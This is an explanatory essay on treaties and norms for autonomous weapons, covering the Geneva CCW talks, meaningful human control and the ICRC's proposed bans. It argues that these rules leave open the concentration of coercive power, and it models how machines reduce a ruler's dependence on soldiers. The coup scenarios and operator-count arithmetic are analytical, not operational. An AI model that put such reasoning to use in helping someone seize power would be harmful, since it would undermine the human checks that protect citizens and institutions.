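# Treaties and norms on autonomous weapons aimed at preventing the concentration of power

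## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and what concentration of power means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a human choosing each target. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly focusing on how much control people keep over each use of force and whether attacks comply with the laws of war. Another worry is that these weapons could concentrate political power. Rulers have historically needed many people to fight for them, and those people could refuse. If machines took over much of the fighting, a president, a general or the head of a company might command a great deal of force with the cooperation of very few people. Treaties, norms and campaigns could in principle address that danger, but the diplomats who drafted the existing texts were mostly concerned with the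 victims of attacks.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, whatever they look like, and need not use artificial intelligence. States have worked on the definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's draft *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, describes such a weapon as a combination of arms and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes systems whose target parameters were set beforehand by a human, and systems that destroy objects or injure people without killing anyone. The latter point emerged from a dispute over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many other delegations considered the word unnecessary because the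 laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality. The chair kept it and added an explanation of its meaning.

The Turkish outlet Anews explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

A remotely piloted drone leaves no such gap, since an operator watches through its camera and picks the target. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade overran Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi using ground vehicles with machine guns and several types of armed drone. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026), an essay on robotic warfare and political power, notes that no Ukrainian was on the battlefield. But soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the assault was unmanned but not autonomous.

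AI that recommends targets is a separate case because it produces information and people do the firing. In Severini's example, software from the American company Palantir helped Ukrainian forces track Russian units and target them with machine vision during the 2023 counteroffensive. The academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, draw the boundary where a system stops influencing human judgement and starts to carry out the targeting itself.

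Automatic air-defence guns are an awkward case for the functional definition. The American Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. This old system is therefore an autonomous weapon under that definition. It causes less alarm because its task is narrow, since it fires at fast objects coming towards its ship and the crew beside it can turn it off. The GGE's draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

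### The laws of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law, the formal name for the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Three of its rules come up in almost every discussion of autonomous weapons:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
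- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing another weapon or hour, or calling the attack off.

Proportionality is probably the hardest of these to hand to software. Schwarz and Dorsey argue that the weighing depends on context and stays qualitative even when a military puts numbers on it, so a technically accurate strike may still be unlawful. A programmer can train a system to recognise a fuel tank, but the value of destroying it at a given moment, with a given number of people nearby, depends on facts about the wider battle that the camera does not capture. The duties fall on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, and under the GGE on LAWS draft, nobody can transfer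 responsibility to a machine.

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties agreed in September 2026 on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The convention's rules on particular weapons are in its protocols, which are separate agreements that each state can choose whether to accept. Existing protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that joined it.

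The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal even if a large majority supports it. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" this procedure against progress. The GGE's chair reported that the group reached consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026 (UN transcript, 2026), but it did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. A review conference that November gave the group two more years.

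### What concentration of power means

Power concentration is a shift of coercive power to one person, group or state so that it no longer depends on the consent or cooperation of others. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply through force or the threat of it. Dependence is central to this definition. Severini starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that subjects authorise a sovereign to use their combined strength, and infers that citizens can withdraw that strength by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. He calls these "solved problems when robots predominate". This argument from political theory assumes that refusal has in fact restrained rulers, which is a question for historians.

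The concentration can take three forms.

**Within a state**, autonomous weapons reduce the number of people that a ruler, an officer or a company chief needs to seize or keep power. Company chiefs are included because their firms build, update and repair the weapons. Severini thinks coercive capacity is moving from citizens to these firms, and cites Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink satellite service to Ukraine in Crimean waters. His examples show that firms have leverage, but not that they can rule. A firm that can withdraw its services is also a check on a government, as well as a power in its own right. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 after its employees protested.

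**Between states**, one government becomes able to coerce others with fewer allies, or with fewer citizens willing to risk their lives. Severini expects wars to become more acceptable at home as casualties fall, which would remove one constraint on a strong state's use of force.

**In the hands of non-state groups**, autonomous weapons can give a militia or a criminal organisation force that once required many followers. The UN human rights office has warned, as Anews reports, that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to such groups unless states prohibit them. This form of concentration is in tension with the other two, because the weapons spread to more groups while each small group gains more force. A rule that only kept autonomous weapons away from militias could leave the governments that retained them relatively stronger, so reducing one form may worsen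 another.

Military strength is different from concentration of power. A state with a million conscripts is strong, but it depends on those conscripts turning up. Ukraine turned to robots because it is short of soldiers and faces an enemy with more than three times its population. The robots make Ukraine better able to defend itself, but they do not by themselves free the country's leaders from voters, courts or the army's own officers. Conversely, a few thousand armed machines around a presidential palace would add little to a country's defences against invasion but might decide who governs it.

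Concentration of power is a different problem from loss of control, in which weapons act against the wishes of everyone, including their commander. Concentration requires weapons that reliably carry out the commander's orders. A reported incident from Ukraine illustrates the difference. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes seven Russian V2U attack drones that left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If no one intended this, it was a failure of control, and engineers could try to correct it. The correction would not stop a commander from deliberately sending the drones against a crowd, and it might make them more useful to him.

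### How much autonomy exists in fielded weapons

The public evidence comes mainly from the war in Ukraine, and it has changed quickly. In 2025 specialists saw little autonomy there. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) came to a similar conclusion.

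Both armies now use a narrower function, terminal guidance, in large numbers of drones. With the Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, the operator locks onto a target and onboard software then follows it by its contrast and movement. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone still completes the attack. According to CSIS, the standard version does not classify the object it follows. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the costlier Lancet, whose targets people also choose. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, relaying an August 2026 Business Insider report, describes the same arrangement in Ukrainian drones and states that Ukraine is not fighting with fully automated weapons. Because a person chooses the target in all these cases, these drones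 fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, although news reports often call them AI drones.

The best-documented case that does seem to meet the definition is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians at a petrol station. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of a New York Times investigation, the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Operators apparently sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there,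 according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

The missing antennas are not conclusive evidence. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without an antenna could simply be flying a programmed route. The case therefore depends on the code. Ukrainian specialists read that code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed module was its product. In the Polish account, Bondar says that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. The Insider reports her judgement without that condition.

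CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication and carried a neural network for recognising vehicles, buildings and people. Drones from the time of the May 2025 incident may therefore have had a link to an operator. V2Us may also coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings, but Bondar acknowledges that this is an inference from images.

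The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian test is thinner. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) shares its title with a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, in which a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described the test. According to Tom's Hardware, which relays the interview, the Ukrainians sent ten drones to the front with no video link, set to attack whatever they found. Operators of piloted drones that flew over afterwards concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody watched the attack, and the account comes from one man. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and qualifies the report with "if confirmed". Severini, writing two weeks after the interview, treats such killings of soldiers as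 confirmed, which is more than this evidence supports.

Claims of wider use are increasing. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of self-targeting Molniya drones every day around Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. If he is right, Russia now uses such drones routinely. But the details he gives, such as steering by landmarks and flying without constant contact, could also describe drones that only navigate autonomously. Accounts of the larger Shahed-type drones conflict. Gwara Media (2026) reported in September that Beskrestnov had told an interviewer it was a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, while Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4, a Russian drone of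 that family, as already finding and striking targets on its own. Bondar found no public evidence that the swarms the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has advertised since 2021 have been deployed.

All of these are expendable flying bombs that people build, load with images, point at an area and launch. None of the reports describes machines that could hold a city, guard a ruler or break up a demonstration without soldiers, so arguments about autonomous armies concern a possible future. The question for that future is who would command armed machines, how many one person would command, and who could stop that person.

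## What human control and the laws of war require, and what they leave open

Campaigners and many governments want autonomous weapons to remain under meaningful human control, which means that people must keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use of force. States have not agreed on a definition. Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into use in 2013. According to Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), the group preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" varies with the context and "effective" or "sufficient" depends on an outcome. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to "judgement" or "intervention" because it covers both a person's reasoning and the steps that make a weapon carry out that person's intention.

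The idea of human control over weapons is older than the phrase. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines that explode when someone touches or approaches them, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there. The explosive may be the same in both, but remotely detonated mines fall outside the ban because a person, who can be a single soldier, decides when they explode and whom they hit.

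### From a phrase to treaty provisions

In 2019 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic prepared treaty elements for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition. They divided meaningful human control into three sets of components:

- Decision-making: the operator understands the surroundings, how the system works and what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
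- Technological: the system is predictable and reliable, passes relevant information to the operator, and allows a person to intervene after activation.
- Operational: people limit where and for how long the weapon operates, what it may target, and how much time passes between the legal assessment and the strike.

Human Rights Watch does not think any of these is sufficient alone. Together they describe what an operator needs to direct a weapon responsibly. They do not cover the operator's superiors, or what happens if the operator and a colleague disagree.

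The campaign's proposal follows the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates all others. It would prohibit weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control, such as complex machine-learning systems whose effects nobody can predict or explain. It would also prohibit weapons that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound, which Human Rights Watch considers an affront to human dignity and a likely source of discrimination. States would have to take positive steps to keep control of the remaining weapons. A general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force" would apply throughout. The drafters chose that term partly because it also appears in human rights law, so the obligation would cover police operations as well as war.

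The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war and assists victims of war, also supports two tiers of rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that after the review conference in November 2026, the ICRC again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC argues mainly from what happens to people in an attack. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

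For autonomous weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only "military objectives by nature" as targets, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can gain and lose its status as a lawful target, becoming one while it carries troops and ceasing to be one when it returns to civilian use. A weapon instructed to attack the bus while it was carrying troops might strike after it had returned to civilian use.

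### The GGE's elements

The elements the GGE adopted in September 2026 are less demanding. They are non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and they developed from the December 2025 draft, which states changed the following summer.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do. On the day of adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record an interpretation under which a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, according to a UN transcript. He said the group had considered and rejected proposals worded in those terms. Under this interpretation, a weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. It remains inside if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the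 system decides which ones to strike. This boundary matters for fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch. Some delegations feared that excluding them would make the definition too narrow, according to a UN transcript of the final week.

The prohibitions in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 largely restate existing law. The draft would bar anyone from using an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately, or that is otherwise incapable of lawful use. It would also bar them from using one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and from directing one at civilians. States would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that are incapable of lawful use, apart from the minimum they need for training and for developing countermeasures. The ICRC asked for additions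 in August so that the text would "not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

The draft's regulated tier requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures including these:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible restrict the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.
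- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The draft uses the word "should" and gives no figures for hours, square kilometres or engagements. A commander who sent a fleet against military vehicles in one city for a month, with a ceiling of 50,000 engagements, would have limited the target type, area, duration and number of engagements. The commander would still have to show that he could anticipate and control the effects, which would be difficult in a city full of civilians but perhaps easy along an empty stretch of front. The rule against changing mission parameters also means that a weapon follows the parameters it was given, whatever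 the aims of the person who set them.

States weakened some of this during 2026. The ICRC complained in August that the new draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, and it proposed a paragraph to restore the limit. In the final days, Russia, the United States and others obtained more changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The limits on duration, area and number of engagements may have survived in some form, because Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions and In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the elements specify how people exercise control, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference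 of the High Contracting Parties*.

Accounts differ on which law the adopted text covers. Human Rights Watch reports that states narrowed it from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The summary by In den Bosch refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be wider. According to a UN transcript, one delegate had argued that week that human rights law and custom also apply in wartime. On either account, the provisions on control concern armed conflict, so they probably would not cover a government that turned the weapons on its own institutions in peacetime.

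It is also unclear whether the adopted text attaches the word "human" to "control" as well as to "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended during the last week that it apply to both, but in the automatic transcripts In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate both speak of "control and human judgment". If that is the adopted wording, a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Human Rights Watch still interprets the text as affirming that the law requires human control.

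### The gap argument

The harms that campaigners cite are mostly harms to the people under attack. In November 2026 Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots named unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers was not on their list. The argument that existing standards leave this danger open has four steps:

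1. The standards apply to a weapon's use or to an attack.
2. They require that some human has control, and do not specify how many humans must agree.
3. A force can therefore satisfy them while answering to one person.
4. So compliance does not by itself prevent power concentration.

This is an inference from the wording of the proposals, and neither Human Rights Watch nor ICRC presents it as an objection to them.

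The opening premise holds only if it covers weapons as well as their use. Human Rights Watch wants to ban the development and production of some weapons, and the GGE's December draft covers acquisition, transfer and legal reviews before deployment, so a state could break these rules without attacking anyone. But each rule still concerns a type of weapon or a way of using it. None limits how many weapons a state may hold, specifies who may command all of them at once, or gives anyone the power to countermand that person's orders. The limit on the scale of an operation comes closest, but a commander can comply with it and still order another operation the next day.

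The December draft requires a legal assessment "by a human", in the singular. Similarly, Sari (2026) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A "responsible chain of command" does suggest that several people are involved, but the draft sets no minimum number. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes three levels of command: strategic command turns political aims into military goals, operational command turns those goals into missions, and tactical command directs the weapons. The purpose of this chain is to pass orders down. Subordinates may, and sometimes must, refuse an unlawful order, but a lawful order does not need their agreement.

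In this premise, a force answers to one person if that person's orders take effect without passing through people who could refuse them. This is different from having a single commander-in-chief, which almost every army has. No present-day drone fleet answers to one person completely, because drones still need people to charge, arm and repair them. The premise is about what the standards permit, and does not predict that any government will build such a force.

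### Three cases

Suppose a general commands 100,000 armed drones in a war and personally approves every strike, all of them lawful. If he picks each target himself, the drones are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition, so the special rules on autonomy mostly do not apply. He still has to obey the ordinary laws of war, and he does. If he instead approves categories of target within set areas and times, the drones are autonomous weapons, but he can satisfy the GGE's controls by setting suitable limits. Either way, he directs firepower that would once have required tens of thousands of soldiers, and a government that feared him could find no violation to charge him with.

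Suppose the president sends the same fleet to surround parliament. The drones hover over the exits without firing, and the frightened members vote to give the president new powers. The laws of war do not apply, because there is no armed conflict. Even in wartime they cover only some threats, such as threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids. The general obligation that Human Rights Watch proposes would extend to law enforcement, but it would require human control over force, which the president has. The siege would almost certainly violate the country's constitution and its human rights obligations, but somebody would have to enforce those against the person who commands the fleet.

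The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons prohibits threatening to use them as well as using them, and Human Rights Watch cites this as a precedent for a broad ban. A clause against threatening a legislature with autonomous weapons, however, would be a new proposal.

An anti-missile battery is the opposite case. Like the Phalanx, it fires without waiting for its crew once it is in automatic mode, so it would fail any test that requires a person to consider and approve each engagement. The battery would do better under Human Rights Watch's components, which count a narrow type of target, a small area and an off switch towards control. But even if it failed every version of the test, it could not occupy a ministry or arrest a judge. It might strengthen one state against another by blunting retaliation, which is a different kind of concentration. The general has complete control, so a standard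 that measures control will miss his alarming power over his own government, while catching a battery that gives its crew no such power.

### Would a ban on targeting people be enough?

The proposal most likely to close the gap is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC suggested a paragraph against developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. Most of the ICRC's reasons are humanitarian, but one bears directly on rulers. The ICRC warns that governments may use such weapons in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog in December,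 returned to the case for a ban.

This would help a good deal in the president's case. The ban would cover development as well as use, so a government that respected it would have no stock of machines ready to hunt people in the streets. Members of parliament would have less to fear from a hovering drone if they knew it needed an operator to fire, because an operator may refuse.

The ban would leave three kinds of force available. It does not cover drones whose operators choose every target, so a small crew of loyal operators could still besiege a building. Autonomous weapons that attack vehicles and equipment would also remain legal. GIGA lists the Israeli Harpy, which suppresses air defences, as a weapon that already works with no human in the loop. An officer planning a coup could use such weapons against the tanks and radars of units loyal to the government. Finally, a government could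 adapt permitted machines. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may modify or misuse anti-personnel systems, and GIGA observes that drones that track people use the same vision software as drones that deliver medical supplies. The ban would make an autonomous force much less useful against a population, but one person could still control a force that complied with it.

### Would control of every attack spread power?

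Requiring real human control of each attack might spread power as a side effect, because it could take many operators, each of whom could refuse to approve a strike. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the general spends one minute on each of 100,000 strikes, he needs about 1,670 hours, or 69 days without sleep, and a minute is little time to decide whether to kill someone. If one operator can supervise ten drones at a time, launching the whole fleet of 100,000 at once takes 10,000 operators. GIGA doubts that supervisors can monitor, understand and override fast-moving systems in real time, so each operator might handle fewer than ten drones, and the fleet would then need more operators. Under a strict reading of meaningful human control, one person could not direct a very large fleet in heavy fighting.

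Governments have not accepted that reading. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, says that during the talks In den Bosch asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its targets. On the day of adoption, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the references to control create no standard beyond the existing laws of war and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Reuters reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

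According to ThePrint, the draft presents human judgement and control as a way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war. If that is the purpose of control, a government can argue that a more accurate weapon needs less of it. Article 36's choice of the word "meaningful" avoided tying the human role to context or outcome, but the GGE's term "context-appropriate" ties it to context again.

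The general's task is manageable under the looser reading. He could divide his drones into 200 groups of 500 and approve an area, a type of target and a time limit for each group. This would take him 100 hours at half an hour per group.

A coup might need far fewer machines than a war. At ten drones per operator, 300 drones around a parliament would need 30 operators, whom the president could select for loyalty. Even if one operator refused to carry out a strike, nothing in the December draft prevents the commander from assigning it to another. The number of operators is therefore a weak safeguard unless a rule protects their right to refuse or requires several of them to agree.

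### Do accountability rules already restrain commanders?

International criminal law can already hold a commander liable for crimes by subordinates under his effective command and control. The GGE's December draft would also require states to ensure individual accountability and to have effective mechanisms for investigating possible violations. An officer who expects to be tried for unlawful attacks has a reason to avoid them. In a country with working courts, he also has a reason not to attempt a coup, but that reason comes from domestic law.

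The international rules on accountability punish unlawful attacks, and seizing power is not in itself a war crime, so the general in the example has broken none of them. Accountability also comes after the act and depends on prosecutors, judges and police who can act against the accused. If a coup succeeds, its leader may appoint all of them. A foreign or international court might still issue a warrant, but someone would have to arrest the leader.

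Holding people accountable can also conflict with spreading power. GIGA describes an "accountability void", in which responsibility is divided among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers until nobody clearly bears it. The simplest remedy is to have one commander authorise everything and answer for it, but that would concentrate command. A rule requiring several people to approve an order would have to make each of them answerable for approving it.

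Despite these objections, the conclusion that compliance does not prevent the concentration of power still holds. It requires only that some force could be lawful, under human control and obedient to one person, and a moderate-sized fleet operating under the GGE's elements could be all three. Such a fleet would not necessarily make its commander a ruler, since that depends on whether the soldiers it replaces would have stopped him.

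## Human soldiers as a check on rulers, and what replacing them could change

The argument that autonomous weapons could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers has four premises:

1. A ruler needs many armed people to seize or keep power.
2. Those people sometimes refuse orders.
3. Rulers know this, and the prospect of refusal restrains them.
4. Machines could do enough of the soldiers' work to remove that restraint.

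Political scientists have collected a good deal of evidence on what soldiers do when a ruler sends them against a crowd. They know much less about how often rulers held back because they expected soldiers to refuse, since orders that were never given leave few traces. The premise that autonomous weapons would carry out orders soldiers might refuse is a forecast.

### What rulers pay for support

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed selectorate theory from the 1990s onwards to explain how leaders stay in office by rewarding their supporters. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It may be about half the voters in a two-party democracy, and a few thousand officers, officials and business owners in a dictatorship. If a leader divides a budget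 R equally among a coalition of W people as private rewards, each member gets R/W. Each share is larger when the coalition is small, so private rewards are more effective there, while leaders who need millions of supporters do better to spend the money on roads, schools and other goods that benefit everyone.

The size of the selectorate, S, also affects loyalty. A coalition member who backs a rival may not get a place in the rival's coalition. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of getting one is W/S. If a leader needs 5,000 supporters and can draw them from a million people, that chance is 0.5 per cent, so most members have good reason to stay loyal.

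Heather Roff applied the theory to autonomous weapons in 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that authoritarian rulers would want these weapons mainly for use at home. Police, militias and mercenaries expect money or status for repressing people, and may turn on a ruler who stops providing them. A ruler who linked autonomous weapons to facial recognition and to records of people's movements and social media could repress people without giving anyone money or status for it. He might even intimidate his own coalition instead of rewarding it.

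Roff discussed two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose officials want something in return for their support. She accepted this but replied that every past system of repression depended on "fickle" humans, so nobody has yet seen what a ruler could do without them. Her reply makes history a less certain guide, but it does not show that a ruler could manage without officials such as tax collectors. The second objection is that people eventually rise up against surveillance and terror. Roff thought this would depend on the type of regime, its technology, and whether it had foreign aid or other income that did not come from its people.

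A reader who commented on the Duck of Minerva post made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. Even if riot-control robots needed many remote operators, the ruler would need fewer loyal people than before. Digital records would help superiors watch the operators closely, and a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators working in the same place.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler who builds a strong army to protect himself also gives its officers the means to depose him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Rulers commonly respond by coup-proofing their forces, for example by promoting relatives over abler officers or by creating rival units that watch one another. But Dworschak, in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, cites recent work that links such units to defection because they are harder to oversee and cause grievances among soldiers. He argues that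 the effect depends strongly on why the government divided its forces.

A dangerous enemy can make an army more loyal. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that officers who overthrow their government in wartime still have to defeat the enemy, so a stronger enemy gives them more reason to leave the government in place.

An army can also betray a ruler without a coup, by staying in its barracks while a crowd or a rebel movement removes him. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) formally models both kinds of disloyalty and concludes that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive regime change intact, and so have little reason to save the ruler. In his model, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime's elite.

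A line of algebra, much simpler than Paine's own model, gives the idea. Suppose an army that fights for the ruler saves him with probability p and then receives a benefit w. If it fights and loses, it gets nothing. If it stands aside, it gets s from the new government. The army fights when

p × w > s

Let w be 10. A weak army might have p = 0.5 and expect s = 2, because the new government would probably disband it. It fights, because pw is 5, which is more than 2. A competent army might have p = 0.8 and s = 9, because any government would want to keep it. It stands aside, because pw is 8, which is less than 9. If the rebels plan to shoot the officers, s falls to zero and the competent army fights too.

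Machines have no stake in the next government, so a ruler could have a competent force without worrying that the machines would stand aside. The people who command and operate them would still face that choice. The ruler would also face a new danger, because plotters who captured the command system of an autonomous force might acquire all of it in working order, whereas a coup by human officers may split an army. The plotters would then be better placed to fight a foreign enemy, which weakens the restraint that McMahon and Slantchev describe.

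### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler has 100,000 guards and considers replacing them with 100,000 armed machines run by 5,000 operators who each supervise 20. He pays each guard or operator an ordinary wage, plus a loyalty bonus to make a change of government unattractive to them.

| | 100,000 guards | 5,000 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wage per person | $6,000 | $12,000 |
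| Loyalty bonus per person | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Total wages | $600 million | $60 million |
| Total loyalty bonuses | $400 million | $100 million |
| Upkeep of machines, at $6,000 each | none | $600 million |
| Total per year | $1 billion | $760 million |

Each operator gets five times a guard's bonus, yet the ruler spends a quarter as much on bonuses in total. He could raise the bonus to $80,000 per operator before the total matched what the guards' bonuses cost him. The saving on the whole force is smaller and depends on the cost of the machines. If upkeep cost more than $8,400 per machine, the automated force would be more expensive than the guards, though a ruler who feared his guards might still prefer it. If each operator could manage only ten machines, he would need 10,000 operators and $200 million for their bonuses.

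Surveillance also becomes easier. With one informer for every 50 people, the ruler needs 2,000 informers among the guards but only 100 among the operators.

Refusal would also have less effect. If a tenth of the guards refuse to fire on a crowd, the ruler has 90,000 left. But if a tenth of the operators refuse, the other 4,500 can keep every machine working by running about 22 each, provided those who refuse do not lock or sabotage their machines first.

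On the other hand, each operator becomes more dangerous to the ruler. A plotter who wanted 12,000 guards would have to win over most of them, or at least their officers, and somebody would probably reveal the plot. To control 12,000 machines, he would need only 600 operators. The operators' skills may also make them hard to replace, so the ruler would have to satisfy them more fully, even though there are fewer of them. In selectorate theory, if only 50,000 people can do the job, 5,000 operators give a ratio of winning coalition to selectorate (W/S) of 10 per cent, the same as for 100,000 guards drawn from a million eligible people.

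### Evidence on refusal

Some statistical evidence supports the claim that soldiers can bring down a government by refusing to obey. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth analysed 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They recorded each campaign in its peak year, and counted it as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They recorded a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and excluded routine individual desertions. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

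Nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often when security forces defected. In a regression on 94 of these campaigns, defection multiplied the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 46. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 33 per cent chance of success without defections would have about a 96 per cent chance with them. An estimate this large from 94 cases is probably imprecise. Among 173 violent campaigns, the effect of defection was small and not statistically significant.

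These figures do not establish that defection caused the successes. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data do not record the order of events within a campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the government was already losing. The data may also omit campaigns that troops crushed at the start, which would make refusal look more common than it is. Large-scale defection occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without it. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, civilians or officials shifted their loyalty in many of the European revolutions of 1989, but the security forces did not.

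They had also expected nonviolent protest to win over more soldiers than armed revolt, but they found no significant difference across 267 campaigns. One reason may be that a single yes-or-no measure hides different kinds of disloyalty. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated these and found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers and police more likely to shirk, criticise the regime, voice support for the opposition or withdraw their support from the government. Soldiers and police are more likely to desert or switch sides during violent campaigns.

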